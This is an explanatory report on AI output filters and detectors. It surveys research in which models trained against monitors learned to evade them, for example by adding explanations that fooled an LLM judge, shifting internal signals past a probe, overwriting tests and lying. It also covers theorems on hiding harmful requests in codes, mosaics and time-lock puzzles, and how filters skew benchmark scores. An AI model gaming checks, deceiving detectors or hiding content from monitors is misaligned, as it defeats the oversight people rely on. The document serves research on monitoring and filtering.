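In a comparable Google run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, the frequency of hacking-related terms stayed roughly constant, which is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the fall. The affected run was small and not part of any production model.

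Anthropic has more than once accidentally trained models against their chain of thought (CoT), or written reasoning, according to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* by Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Redwood argues that such incidents make it harder to know how well current models are aligned, because evaluators may take bad behaviour for an honest mistake. Later models could also pick up the effects of this training if developers train them on reasoning from the affected models. Redwood adds that Anthropic's risk report did not rely much on reading the models' reasoning.

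### How far this applies to filters on answers

The OpenAI and Google results don't show that training against an output filter must fail, because reasoning is unusually easy to disguise. A model can drop every mention of a shortcut from its reasoning and still take it, without lowering its task score. An output filter checks the harmful product itself. To get weapons instructions past the filter, the model has to change the instructions, and a version vague enough to pass may be of little use to anyone.

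Models can learn to evade detectors that read only answers. Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B without any written reasoning and penalised its final output. They ran each experiment ten times, and most runs still ended with the model cheating, whether the detector was a probe or a language-model judge.

Although the judge, Qwen3 235B, was a much larger model, fairly simple tricks worked on it. The share of cheating answers with a block of explanation after the code was 5% in training without a judge and 29% in training with one. The share that printed labelled test cases, which made the overwritten tests look legitimate, rose from 5% to 21%. Each trick was only weakly correlated with the judge's errors, so no single one explains the evasion.

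The probe failed in two stages. The model first found ways of cheating that the probe already missed. Later, the model's internal signals changed, so the same text scored lower on the probe than it would have with the original model. Wong and colleagues consider the second stage more worrying because changed signals could also break other tools that read them. This change is a particular concern for filters like Anthropic's, which use a probe as their first check.

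#### What tips training towards evasion

A detector's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of how well it held up during training. Wong and colleagues simulated detectors that were right 70% or 90% of the time and made their mistakes at random. These did at least as well as real detectors of equal or higher accuracy, because random mistakes have no pattern for the model to exploit. Four language-model judges performed similarly before training, but the more capable ones tended to hold up better during it.

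Cundy and Gleave found a similar pattern with lies. Their dataset had about 65,000 examples, each with a true answer and a false one. In one example, a finance chief asks an app's assistant whether anything unusual has happened, and the false answer conceals an incident recorded in the app's log. A lie detector that read a model's internal signals helped label the answers for training. An undetected lie was worth 2 points, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1.

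Given those numbers, lying at random earns more reward than honesty only if the detector catches fewer than a third of lies. But when Cundy and Gleave trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO, the model lied in more than 85% of its answers once the detection rate fell below roughly 70–75%. GRPO's repeated attempts at each question let the model learn which lies the detector missed.

Another method, DPO, trains a model on pairs of answers written in advance, which leaves much less room for such exploration. Models trained that way lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates.

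Penalizing the model for diverging from the original model also reduced lying. With a detection rate of about 70%, lying fell towards zero as the penalty increased. When the penalty was very low, the answers followed a single template that opened with a note of caution and vague "initial reports". The original model was already fairly honest, so staying close to it kept the trained model honest. Developers can't count on the same benefit if their original model tends to lie.

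In the programming experiments, small and infrequent detector penalties left the cheating in place, while large ones encouraged evasion. In 40% of runs at the harshest setting, the model ended up giving only wrong answers because this lowered the probe's score. Wong and colleagues tried discarding flagged attempts instead of penalising them. This brought no benefit with a judge. With a probe, it prevented the change in internal signals, though the model could still cheat in ways the probe had always missed.

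Easier problems reduced cheating because the model could earn reward by solving them honestly. With no detector, every run on the hard problems ended in cheating, compared with 60% of runs on the easy ones. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a general way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common.

Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to two other faults. In a medical chat task, the model learned to agree with patients who suggested a wrong diagnosis. The first judge reduced this somewhat. A stronger judge with a lower threshold, combined with easier problems, reduced it to the level of a model trained without the loophole, with no loss of accuracy. In a biography task, the improved design fully suppressed invented facts, which the original had not reduced at all. An improved probe reduced them only slightly.

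The medical result is encouraging because flattery is very hard to filter in a live product. A false alarm during training doesn't deprive any user of an answer, so the developer can use a much more sensitive detector. However, all these experiments used one small model and faults that the researchers already knew how to measure.

### Training a model to suit its filter

Ball and Haupt (2026), in *Don't Walk the Line*, propose a different reward. Their filter blocks any answer whose score *t*, from 0 to 1, is above a threshold of 0.5. Training a model simply to avoid blocks can push its answers to just below the threshold, where the filter makes the most mistakes. Their method, Boundary Guidance, rewards distance from the threshold in either direction:

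reward = *u* + |*t* − 0.5|

The term *u* is a usefulness score from another model. A harmful answer that the filter scores at 0.45 gets through but earns only 0.05 from the second term. Answers that the filter scores at 0.02 and 0.98 both earn 0.48, because it can confidently pass the first and block the second.

If the developer has chosen the threshold well, blocking and passing an output are equally good at that point. Blocking becomes the better choice as the filter's score rises, and passing as it falls, so the system works worst at the threshold. This argument fails if the filter is confidently wrong about some kind of harm, because the reward would then encourage more of that harm.

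The method does not necessarily lower *p*, because the second term rewards a clearly harmful answer as much as a clearly safe one. The reward is meant to improve the combined system, not to make the model safe on its own.

#### Measured gains

Ball and Haupt trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 and one Gemma model, using Meta's Llama Guard 2 as the filter. The 7,880 training prompts included attempted bypasses, plainly harmful requests and ordinary ones. GPT-4.1 then graded each model together with its filter, for helpfulness from 1 to 4 and harmfulness from 0 to 3. Blocked answers got the lowest score on both scales.

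Harmfulness fell for all four models. Helpfulness rose significantly for two of them and did not change significantly for the others. However, a comparison with models trained on the usefulness score alone makes the boundary term look less important:

| Average harmfulness, with the filter on | Before training | Usefulness score only | Usefulness score and boundary term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
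| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

For the Qwen models, the usefulness score accounts for most of the improvement. Only Gemma clearly benefited from the boundary term.

Ball and Haupt also trained models on the boundary term alone to isolate its effect, and had a second judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, grade the results. Neither judge was used in training. The table shows the changes relative to the untrained model with the same filter.

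| Boundary term alone | Helpfulness, GPT-4.1 | Helpfulness, Gemini | Harmfulness, GPT-4.1 | Harmfulness, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −0.73 | −0.84 | −0.25 | −0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.03 | −0.24 | −0.17 | −0.39 |
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.04 | −0.20 | −0.05 | −0.24 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +0.04 | +0.15 | −0.09 | −0.04 |

Every model was still rated less harmful when outside judges did the grading. This is good evidence that the models had not merely learned to fool Llama Guard, since the outside judges should then have rated them worse. Only the largest model was still rated more helpful, and the smallest had learned to refuse almost everything. Ball and Haupt did not run this second grading on the main version of their method.

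The experiments include only one training run per setting, with answers of at most 96 tokens. They leave open what happens when a developer trains a model for one filter and deploys it with another. This would matter in practice because companies often update their filters.

One failed variant shows how such training could make the underlying model worse. For requests that looked unsafe, Ball and Haupt rewarded answers that were more clearly unsafe, expecting the filter to catch them easily. The models refused less often and wrote more explicit harmful answers. Llama Guard blocked 305 answers from the largest model, up from 33. But it also missed some, and the system's harmfulness rose for three of the four models. Without the filter, users would have received the blocked answers too.

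### Keeping some detectors out of training

A detector that helped train a model is no longer an independent test of it. MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, argues that developers should therefore use their misalignment detectors only to test finished models.

Suppose 10% of a developer's training methods produce an aligned model, and 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones pass a test. Out of 100 models, 9 of the 10 aligned ones pass, and so do 9 of the 90 misaligned ones, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead trains every model to pass, and models can easily learn to pass without becoming aligned, they all pass and the chance is about 10%, the same as without the test.

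MacDermott compares this to looking for a French speaker by asking strangers to translate a sentence. The test works if they don't expect it. If a poster announces the sentence and a large prize in advance, anyone can look up the translation.

Holding a test back from training may provide little assurance. If only 1% of models are aligned and the test is only twice as likely to pass an aligned model as a misaligned one, a model that passes has just a 2% or so chance of being aligned. Training methods are also unlikely to be independent, and if they share a weakness, discarding a model that fails and trying another method may achieve nothing.

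The other side of the argument is that a developer who knows about a fault should repair it. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, points out that the odds that a passing model is aligned are a product:

odds after passing = odds before the test × how much likelier aligned models are to pass

Training on a detector usually makes the detector less useful for catching misaligned models, but it may make the model more likely to be aligned. In MacDermott's example, if training on the test made 60% of models aligned, the developer would do better than 50% even if the test became useless. If training on it made only 20% aligned, holding the test back would be better.

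Training models until one passes is also expensive. Only 18 in 100 models pass in MacDermott's example, so the developer would have to train between five and six on average to get one that does. Few companies could afford to discard most of the frontier models they train. The reply suggests using good detectors on cheaper trial runs to learn which training methods work. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* likewise says that iterating, or even training, against detectors can be useful for developing remedies, and more so the more robust the detector is. However, it is hard to tell whether a score improved because the model did or because the detector became less reliable.

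Developers can avoid much of this dispute when an expert can recognise the harm by reading the answer, as with weapons instructions. They can take the answers the filter caught, have people write or check better ones, and train the model to imitate those. This training doesn't reward the model for getting past the filter. Developers still need a separate test of whether it fixed the problem, and Cundy and Gleave recommend extra monitoring that isn't used in training.

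That separate test has to be substantially different from the training detector. When Wong and colleagues trained models against one language-model judge, its accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges, which were not used in training, fell by 30% to 34%. A second language model with a similar prompt may therefore miss most of what the first one misses. In the programming task, running the original tests would have exposed the cheating no matter how well the model explained it.

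## Mathematical limits on filtering

Developers can lower a filter's miss rate with better training data, more computing power or access to the request as well as the answer. Several theorems concern whether the miss rate can reach zero while harmless text still gets through. Each depends on assumptions about what the model can write, what the filter can see or how long the filter can run.

One example illustrates most of the mathematical limits on filtering. Suppose a chatbot knows which of 16 finalists won a baking contest, and a filter has to keep the winner's name secret until the broadcast.

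### Deciding what a text does

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, call a filter exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. Assuming that the model could produce any finite text, they prove that an exact filter exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some program eventually reaches the right verdict on every text. The policy must be decidable because an exact filter would itself be such a program.

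A program can enforce a ban on certain phrases by searching the text for them, but rules about what computer code does when it runs are generally undecidable, which means no program can check them correctly in every case. Suppose a filter must block any code that reveals a winner's name, and the chatbot writes a program that searches the whole numbers for one with some unusual property and prints the name if it finds one. The program reveals the name only if the search ends. Running it gives an answer only if the search ends, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine, for every program, whether it will end. The filter could block every program that contains the name, but then it would also block programs that never print it.

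*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) applied this reasoning to chatbots. It assumes that the filter judges programs by their behaviour and that programs can use unlimited memory. Under these assumptions, Rice's theorem (1953) implies that no program can always answer a question about what other programs compute, unless the answer is the same for all of them. Whether a program is malware is such a question, so no filter can classify every program correctly.

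Amer and colleagues extend the point to instructions in general, but this extension is less secure because they prove a similar result only for a recipient who carries out any instructions exactly, with unlimited time and memory. Real people don't have unlimited time or memory, and Amer and colleagues say of their result that "it is not a theorem about persuasion".

Real computers are also finite. If answers have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, so a table exists that gives the right verdict for each one. Amer and colleagues show that no program can generate these tables for every maximum length.

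Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, studied AI agents with limited memory and running time. These limits make it possible in principle to check an agent's safety, but the check can take impractically long. A tester who can only observe an agent's responses may have to check every state it can reach. For an agent that remembers ten items, each with ten possible values, that is more than 10 billion states. Even a tester who can read the agent's full description can't check it quickly in every case, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. Many agents may still be easy to check.

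### Disguised answers and harmless parts

Another argument from Glukhov and colleagues applies even when answers are short. It assumes that the model can encode its answer, that the user can decode it, and that the filter receives only the encoded answer. If the user and the chatbot have matched each finalist with a cake, the answer "lemon drizzle" reveals the winner. Any text could stand for a forbidden one under some code, so a filter that had to block both plain and encoded versions would have to block everything or nothing.

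A filter that also reads the request, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does, might detect the user setting up the code. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that their strict result doesn't cover such filters.

The user may not need a code. If the finalists have numbers from 1 to 16, four yes-or-no questions identify the winner, because each one can halve the remaining candidates. A filter that checks each answer separately receives only "yes" or "no". Glukhov and colleagues call this a mosaic attack, and their more realistic examples involve malware built from parts that each have legitimate uses. Trajectory Labs' testers relied on the same weakness when they split up hacking tasks for Fable 5.1.

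The attacker has to know how to divide the task and put the pieces back together, and sometimes that is most of the difficulty. For example, someone who can ask for the letters of a secret word in the right order already knows the word. In *Position*, a revised version of the paper, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that attackers may not be able to find the undecidable cases reliably, and consider codes and mosaics more dependable attacks.

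A follow-up, *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024), proposes limiting how much forbidden information a series of answers can leak, partly by randomising responses. If the chatbot answers yes-or-no questions wrongly a quarter of the time, at random, each answer carries about 0.19 bits of information instead of 1. Reliably identifying the winner then takes roughly 20 questions or more instead of four, but honest users also get wrong answers a quarter of the time. The paper likewise finds a trade-off between safety and usefulness.

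### Hiding a request in a time-lock puzzle

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, study what an attacker can do when the filter has less computing power than the model. Their main tool is the time-lock puzzle, which its creator can make quickly but nobody else can open without doing a set amount of computation. The standard version uses repeated squaring:

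solution = *r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

Here *n* is the product of two secret prime numbers. The solver squares *r*, keeps the remainder after dividing by *n*, and repeats this *t* times. With *r* = 2, *n* = 55 and *t* = 10, the results are 4, 16, 36, 31, 26, 16, 36, 31, 26 and 16, so the solution is 16. Each step needs the result of the one before, so using more computers doesn't help.

The creator has a shortcut because they know that 55 = 5 × 11. They can replace the exponent, 2^10 = 1,024, with its remainder after division by (5 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 40. That remainder is 24, and 2^24 also gives 16. The saving is small here, but if *n* has hundreds of digits and *t* is in the billions, the creator needs a few thousand steps while everyone else needs billions. The theorems assume that outsiders have no shortcut, which nobody has proved.

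#### Filters on requests

For input filters, Ball and colleagues assume that the model has much more computing power than the filter. They also assume that the filter must let through ordinary prompts, which are highly varied, and that the filter's designers can query the model but not look inside it. Under these assumptions, for some models, no filter can distinguish certain harmful prompts from ordinary ones.

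Ball and colleagues construct such a model in their proof. A program that writes ordinary prompts makes many random choices between words. They replace these choices with a time-lock puzzle and a harmful request encrypted with its solution. Both look random to anyone who hasn't solved the puzzle, so the prompt reads like any other. The model works back from the words to the choices, solves the puzzle and answers the hidden request, but the filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle.

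This model is artificial, and the theorem doesn't show that today's chatbots behave like it. Ball and colleagues reply that a filter imposed by an outsider who can't see the weights should work on any model, so one counterexample rules out a general guarantee. They also found signs of the same gap in practice. When they disguised harmful requests, the share that Llama Guard 2 let through rose from 34% to between 66% and 88%, depending on the disguise.

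#### Filters on answers

In their output-filter theorem, Ball and colleagues prove that any model has a counterpart, about as fast, whose harmful answers no efficient filter can distinguish from ordinary ones. The counterpart hides the harmful content in a puzzle within an innocent-looking answer, and someone downstream solves the puzzle to recover it. The theorem allows the filter to have more computing power than the model and to read both the prompt and the answer. However, the "downstream environment", meaning the user or the wider world in which the harm happens, must have more computing power than the filter.

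They point out that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. The theorem therefore matters little for plainly written weapons instructions. It is more relevant to their example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. The formal proof uses a puzzle that takes exponentially longer to open than the model takes to run, but a much quicker puzzle would be enough to defeat a filter with a known time limit.

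*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) gives the related example of an ordinary-looking image that carries a secret message no inspection can detect. The paper proposes combining the outputs of several models instead of inspecting one model's. According to *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), combining outputs puts a provable upper limit on the group's risk. How useful that limit is depends on the models in the group.

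#### Filters that rewrite

A filter could also edit a suspicious prompt before passing it on, which might destroy a hidden puzzle. Ball and colleagues counter this with watermarks, which are hidden patterns in a text's word choices. They assume that the watermark survives a certain class of edits and that the filter, again weaker than the model, cannot detect it. A filter limited to those edits cannot reliably remove a harmful request carried by the watermark. The theorem doesn't cover a filter that can rewrite the prompt completely, because no known watermark survives every edit.

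#### What the authors conclude about access

Ball and colleagues conclude that filtering needs about as much computing power as the model, along with access to its architecture and weights. They want government auditors to have that access. In their conference abstract, titled *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, they say that an aligned system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment.

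The theorems rule out a guarantee from certain external filters, but they don't prove that a filter with full access and equal computing power would succeed. The title of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) is broader than the theorems, since some protections read a model's internal signals.

### Whether more filtering reaches zero

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, combine a filter with safety training. They assume that training makes harmful answers less likely without making any of them impossible:

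if P(answer) > 0 before training, then P(answer) > 0 after it

They also assume that the filter can query the model at most *q* times per request, and argue that for any fixed *q*, some harmful output will get through.

In their experiments, the filters sampled candidate answers and selected one that looked safe. One filter judged candidates by keywords, another also considered length and signs of confidence, and a third used some of its queries to set a risk threshold. The prompts included cybersecurity questions in innocent-sounding contexts and requests from a public safety dataset. The table shows the share of answers labelled harmful with the keyword filter, which had the lowest rates.

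| Model | 1 query | 16 queries | 64 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 42% | 28% | 26% |
| Nemotron-Super, 70 billion | 31% | 18% | 15% |
| Nemotron-3-Super, 120 billion | 24% | 12% | 9% |

With 64 queries, the other two filters did between one and four percentage points worse. A more elaborate filter that looked for attack patterns and had the model criticise its own answers didn't reduce harm to zero either. Dutt and colleagues conclude that harm falls as filtering effort rises but levels off above zero.

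A filter that refuses every request lets no harm through, so the lower limit on harm can apply only to filters that have to return some of the model's answers. The limit also depends on *q*. For one type of filter, Dutt and colleagues put it at roughly *d*/*q*, where *d* measures how complex the set of harmful answers is. This approaches zero as *q* grows, so their theorems don't predict that harm will level off at a fixed rate however much work the filter does.

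The measurements don't clearly show a floor either. Going from 16 to 64 queries cut the largest model's rate from 12% to 9%. A simple calculation also suggests that the number of queries wasn't the main limit. If each Llama answer had an independent 42% chance of being harmful, all 16 candidates would be harmful only about once in a million requests, and a perfect judge could almost always find a safe one. The observed rate was 28%, so either the filter often failed to recognise the safe candidates, or some prompts nearly always produced answers that counted as harmful.

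A keyword rule, rather than human graders, also decided which answers counted as harmful. Dutt and colleagues say their results show remaining risk under the conditions they tested and are not definitive lower limits.

### The same limits on safety training

Retraining the model instead of filtering its output doesn't avoid these problems. A model that decides which programs to write is itself a program for sorting them, so Rice's theorem applies to it too. Amer and colleagues prove a similar trade-off for rules such as "write only true statements of arithmetic". A model that never breaks this rule must leave out infinitely many true statements.

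Wolf et al. (2024) studied training directly in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. As Glukhov and colleagues summarise the result, if a model has any chance of behaving badly, some prompt can bring that behaviour out. Training that only lowers the chance therefore can't guarantee safety against every prompt.

However, "any chance at all" is a very weak condition. Language models normally give every token at least a tiny probability, so even an untrained network could write a working exploit by accident. If it chose each token at random from 100,000 options, the chance of producing a particular 200-token text would be 1 in 10^1000. A model can therefore meet the condition in these theorems even when its flaw has been fixed for practical purposes.

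### Protection without a guarantee

Undecidability does not determine how often a filter errs in ordinary use. Amer and colleagues show that for any policy and any pattern of use, there is a filter that blocks every forbidden text and almost never blocks a harmless one. This filter passes only the texts on a finite list of permitted outputs, which is long enough to cover nearly all ordinary use. Perhaps nobody knows how to compile that list, but its existence shows that undecidability is compatible with very low error rates, such as those Anthropic reports for its filters.

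Attackers don't behave like ordinary users, though. Amer and colleagues give a lower limit on the expected loss each time someone uses a system:

expected loss ≥ α × σ × λ

Here α is the chance that the user is an attacker, σ the chance that the attacker gets a forbidden output past the filter, and λ the minimum damage from such an output. If one use in 100,000 comes from an attacker, one attacker in 1,000 succeeds and each success costs at least $1 billion, the expected loss is at least $10 per use, even if the filter rarely errs on ordinary traffic. Amer and colleagues recommend that policies state a tolerable error rate for a specified use and attacker, instead of promising that a system will never produce a given output.

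#### Narrower rules

Filters can enforce some simple rules very well. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an output filter that searched answers for a fixed list of secrets prevented any leaks in 15,000 attacks, while every other defence tested eventually failed. The argument from codes still applies, because a search for exact text can miss a disguised secret. The result therefore covers only the kinds of attack in the test.

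A monitor can also exactly enforce a rule against particular actions if it can observe and stop every action. For example, it can prevent an agent from making a bank transfer without predicting what the agent will do next. Such a rule is less useful when the agent has a tool that runs arbitrary code. Franco and Gershenson show that approving such a tool brings back the original problem, because the danger then lies in the code the tool receives.

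#### Reading the model's internal signals

Glukhov and colleagues left out filters that read a model's internal signals, and the filters in Ball and colleagues' theorems work from outside the model. Reading internal signals could help against a time-lock puzzle, because once the model has solved the puzzle, an activation probe might detect the hidden request in the model's calculations without solving the puzzle again. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) reports that attempts to bypass a model's safeguards cause subtle, structured changes in these signals, and uses those changes to disrupt harmful answers.

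Glukhov and colleagues doubt that probing a model's internal signals can offer guarantees, because a probe is also a trained classifier and makes mistakes. Wong and colleagues' probe, for example, became less reliable when the model's internal signals changed during training. Access to these signals also doesn't make undecidable questions decidable.

#### Fewer attempts and higher costs

An operator can also limit the number of attempts an attacker can make. If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 3,000 attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. If the operator closes the account after ten attempts, the chance is about 1%. Attackers can learn from their failures and open new accounts, so the real benefit is smaller. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating the problem as a computer security problem, with access controls and user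 monitoring. Such measures work best against mosaic attacks, which need many requests, but are less effective if the attacker spreads those requests across different companies' models.

Franco and Gershenson suggest defining safety by how much effort an attack takes. They score each dangerous input by the length in bits of a program that produces it, plus the base-2 logarithm of the program's running time, using whichever program gives the lowest total. A system is safe to level *k* if every dangerous input scores above *k*. Raising *k* by one means the attacker needs a program one bit longer or twice as much running time. Verifying the level takes a lot of computation, because the number of candidate inputs grows exponentially with *k*. In practice, developers use rougher measures of effort, such as the hours testers spend without finding a universal bypass.

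## How filters change what evaluators measure

Anyone who attacks a commercial chatbot to test it, or runs a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) on the public version, is testing the model and its filters together. Such tests can measure the product fairly, but people often use the results to judge the model itself.

### Two models with the same score

Suppose model A gives harmful answers to 20% of the requests in a test, and its output filter misses 1% of those answers. Model B has no filter and gives harmful answers to 0.2% of the same requests. Out of 100,000 requests, A writes 20,000 harmful answers and its filter stops 19,800, while B writes 200. Users of either model receive harmful answers to 200 requests, or 0.2% of the total.

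Statisticians call this an identification problem, because no amount of this kind of data can settle the question. A tester who sees only what reaches the user measures *p* × *m*. Sending more requests makes the estimate of that product more precise, but *p* could still be any value from 0.2% up, with *m* equal to 0.2% divided by *p*. With the filter off, 20 requests would usually be enough to tell A from B, because A would answer at least one harmfully about 99% of the time, and B only about 4% of the time.

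| What the tester can use | What it shows about A | What it shows about B |
|---|---|---|
| Public product without labels | Delivered rate of 0.2% | Delivered rate of 0.2% |
| Public product with a label whenever a filter steps in | *p* is between 0.2% and 20% | *p* is 0.2% |
| Filter logs that include the blocked answers | *p* is 20% | No filter, so *p* is 0.2% |
| The model with its filter off | *p* is 20% | *p* is 0.2% |
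| A helpful-only version | What A is capable of | What B is capable of |

The range in the second row comes from a simple bound. If *d* is the delivered rate and *f* is the share of requests on which the filter stepped in, then

*d* ≤ *p* ≤ *d* + *f*

The lower limit applies if the model would have answered every flagged request harmlessly, and the upper limit if it would have answered every one harmfully. Labels distinguish A from B because B never shows one, but they would not distinguish A from a model with the same filter that would have refused every flagged request anyway. Some of the flagged requests in Anthropic's audit of Fable 5.1 were ones the model would have refused without the filter.

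Evaluators can use logs to check whether a filter is hiding a flaw in the model if the logs contain the model's unfiltered answers. But an input filter stops a request before the model writes anything, and a filter that cuts an answer off partway leaves evaluators only a fragment to grade.

A helpful-only version doesn't separate A from B, because it lacks the training that makes B decline and would probably write the harmful text in both cases. It shows what a model could do if that training failed, which is worth knowing, but it doesn't measure *p*.

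### Blocks that look like refusals

Automated tests often sort answers into refusals and compliance. Unless a test checks whether the model or the filter stopped the answer, it counts the filter's block as a refusal by the model.

Testing models behind a filter makes them look more alike than they are. Anthropic gave its models 112 malicious computer tasks, such as unauthorised surveillance, with no filters in place. Opus 5 refused 93.75% of them and Mythos 5.1 refused 85.71%. If each model had been behind a filter that caught 95% of what it failed to refuse, a tester would have recorded refusal rates of about 99.7% and 99.3%. On 112 tasks, that difference is less than half a task, so the tester could not have noticed that Mythos 5.1, the newer model, refuses less often.

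The error can also make a model look less capable than it is. If Anthropic had kept Fable 5's original hidden restriction on building rival AI models, anyone testing its skill at that work would have rated it as weak, with no label to suggest that a restriction might explain the result. Labels therefore matter to evaluators as well as to customers, even though they give only a range for *p*.

### Answers from another model

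A fallback is harder to account for than a block because the tester gets a real answer from the wrong model. Benchmarks usually run through the API, where the fallback works only if the tester has set it up. Two testers with different settings could therefore get different scores for "Fable" on the same tasks.

How much filters appear to affect a test depends on whether the tester counts runs or turns. In one of Anthropic's tests, teams of Fable 5.1 agents rebuilt computer programs from scratch with the filters on. The fallback model completed at least one turn in 72% of the runs, but under 1% of all turns. Neither figure shows how much the score changed, because a single turn might be routine or might solve the whole problem. Anthropic recommends using these scores only to compare ways of organising the agents.

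Published counts sometimes show how far a score can be trusted. Toolathlon is a set of 108 office and web tasks, which each model attempts three times. With its filters on, Fable 5.1 succeeded in 252 of its 324 attempts (77.8%). The fallback model did some or all of the work in 11 attempts. The filters ended four others, which Anthropic counted as failures. Anthropic ran the comparison models with their filters off, and one of them, Opus 5, scored 80.6%.

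To see whether Fable 5.1 would have beaten Opus 5 without its filters, take the two extremes:

- If the fallback model succeeded in all 11 attempts and Fable would have failed them, Fable's own total is 241, or 74.4%.
- If the fallback model failed all 11 and Fable would have succeeded in those and in the four that the filters ended, its total is 267, or 82.4%.

Opus 5's score lies between the two, so the test doesn't show which model is better, even before allowing for ordinary variation between runs. The filters also may not have lowered Fable's score, because Opus 4.8, which took over in those 11 attempts, scored 79.9% by itself.

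Attack tests have the same weakness. Fable 5.1's failure rate against Gray Swan's first programming attacker mostly reflects the behavior of Opus 4.8, which answered 95% of the requests.

Comparisons between companies add another unknown. On Gray Swan's benchmark of known attacks, attacks succeeded at least once within 15 attempts 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 9.2% of the time against the strongest rival, Gemini 3.7 Flash. Anthropic believes that Gray Swan tests other companies' models through public access points, which may include extra safeguards. Any such safeguards would probably have made the rivals look better, so they are unlikely to explain Anthropic's lead. But Fable 5.1's score includes answers from its fallback model.

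### Lost points and automatic zeros

The clearest measurement of how much filters lower scores comes from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 difficult technical tasks. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%, and Fable 5.1, which has the same weights, scored 55.8%.

The blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) quotes a footnote from Anthropic's launch page, in which the company attributes the gap to tasks where "our earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened". The wording suggests that customers got a more precise filter than the one tested, so the loss on the finished product may be smaller.

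Paddo argues that the safeguards should not have intervened, because the benchmark covers subjects such as physics simulation and formal proofs and has "no cyber in it". That is plausible, but the argument relies on a summary of the subjects, and individual tasks could still have involved something close to hacking.

The gap is less certain than it looks. Each score has a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points, so the 5.1-point difference is about twice its own standard error. Both versions attempted the same tasks, which should make the comparison somewhat firmer. The June pair differed in the same direction, with 45% for Mythos 5 and 42% for Fable 5.

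A five-point loss can change an evaluator's conclusion. Opus 5 scored 52.3%, so Mythos 5.1 leads it by 8.6 points and Fable 5.1 by only 3.5. Someone who tested only the public versions would miss more than half of the underlying model's improvement over Opus 5.

The rule for scoring a flagged task matters as much as how often the filter fires. If a filter flags a share *f* of attempts, then

lost score = *f* × (*s*₁ − *s*₂)

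where *s*₁ is the main model's success rate on those attempts without the filter and *s*₂ is the success rate that the tester records for them. Digital Applied (2026), citing the June system card, reports that 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts at Terminal-Bench fell back partway through. Suppose the share for Fable 5.1 was 20%, and the model alone would have succeeded in 61% of those attempts. A loss of 5.1 points then means that about 35% succeeded after the handover. If the tester had given every flagged attempt a zero instead, the loss would have been about 12 points. Fable 5.1 would have scored about 49%, below Opus 5.

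Some of Anthropic's published scores include such zeros. In OSWorld 2.0, a model carries out 108 long computer tasks using the screen, mouse and keyboard. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 scored zero on any task where the safeguards intervened. Anthropic says this probably lowered their results.

Scores on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, are harder to interpret because the rule for blocked tasks differed between releases. Fable 5 scored zero when its safeguards blocked a task, while for Fable 5.1 a fallback model finished the task. (Paddo reports zeros for both, but Anthropic's system card mentions them only for Fable 5.) The score rose from about 17% to 31.4% between the two versions. Much of that is probably real progress, but some of it may come from no longer counting blocked tasks as failures. Nobody outside the company can tell how much without a count of the zeros.

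Zeros like these matter most when a safety decision depends on the score. A benchmark that understates a model's ability is a nuisance to customers, but evaluators who use it to judge whether a model is dangerous may conclude that the model can't do something when a filter only stopped it.

The November release may have a smaller problem. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports scores of 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 on Terminal-Bench-Science, a related set of research tasks. The close scores are consistent with the more permissive filters in that release, but this is a different benchmark, and the difference is too small to mean much.

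### Reporting which version was tested

Developers can avoid most of these errors by testing the model with and without filters and labeling each result accordingly. Anthropic's September system card largely does this. Its stated policy is to use Mythos 5.1 to measure what the model can do and Fable 5.1 to measure what the public gets.

| Family of tests | Version tested | Filters |
|---|---|---|
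| Hacking ability | Mythos 5.1, through the API | Off |
| Harmful requests, child safety, mental health | The shared model, with and without the consumer site's system prompt | Off |
| Malicious use of agents | The shared model | Off |
| Influence campaigns | Helpful-only version | Off |
| Prompt injection | Fable 5.1 | Blocking filters and fallback on, with injection probes both off and on |
| Main audit of alignment | Mostly Mythos 5.1 itself | Not the focus |
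| Audit of the fallback's effects | Both products | On, except the cybersecurity filter for Mythos |
| General benchmarks | Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1 | Varies by benchmark |

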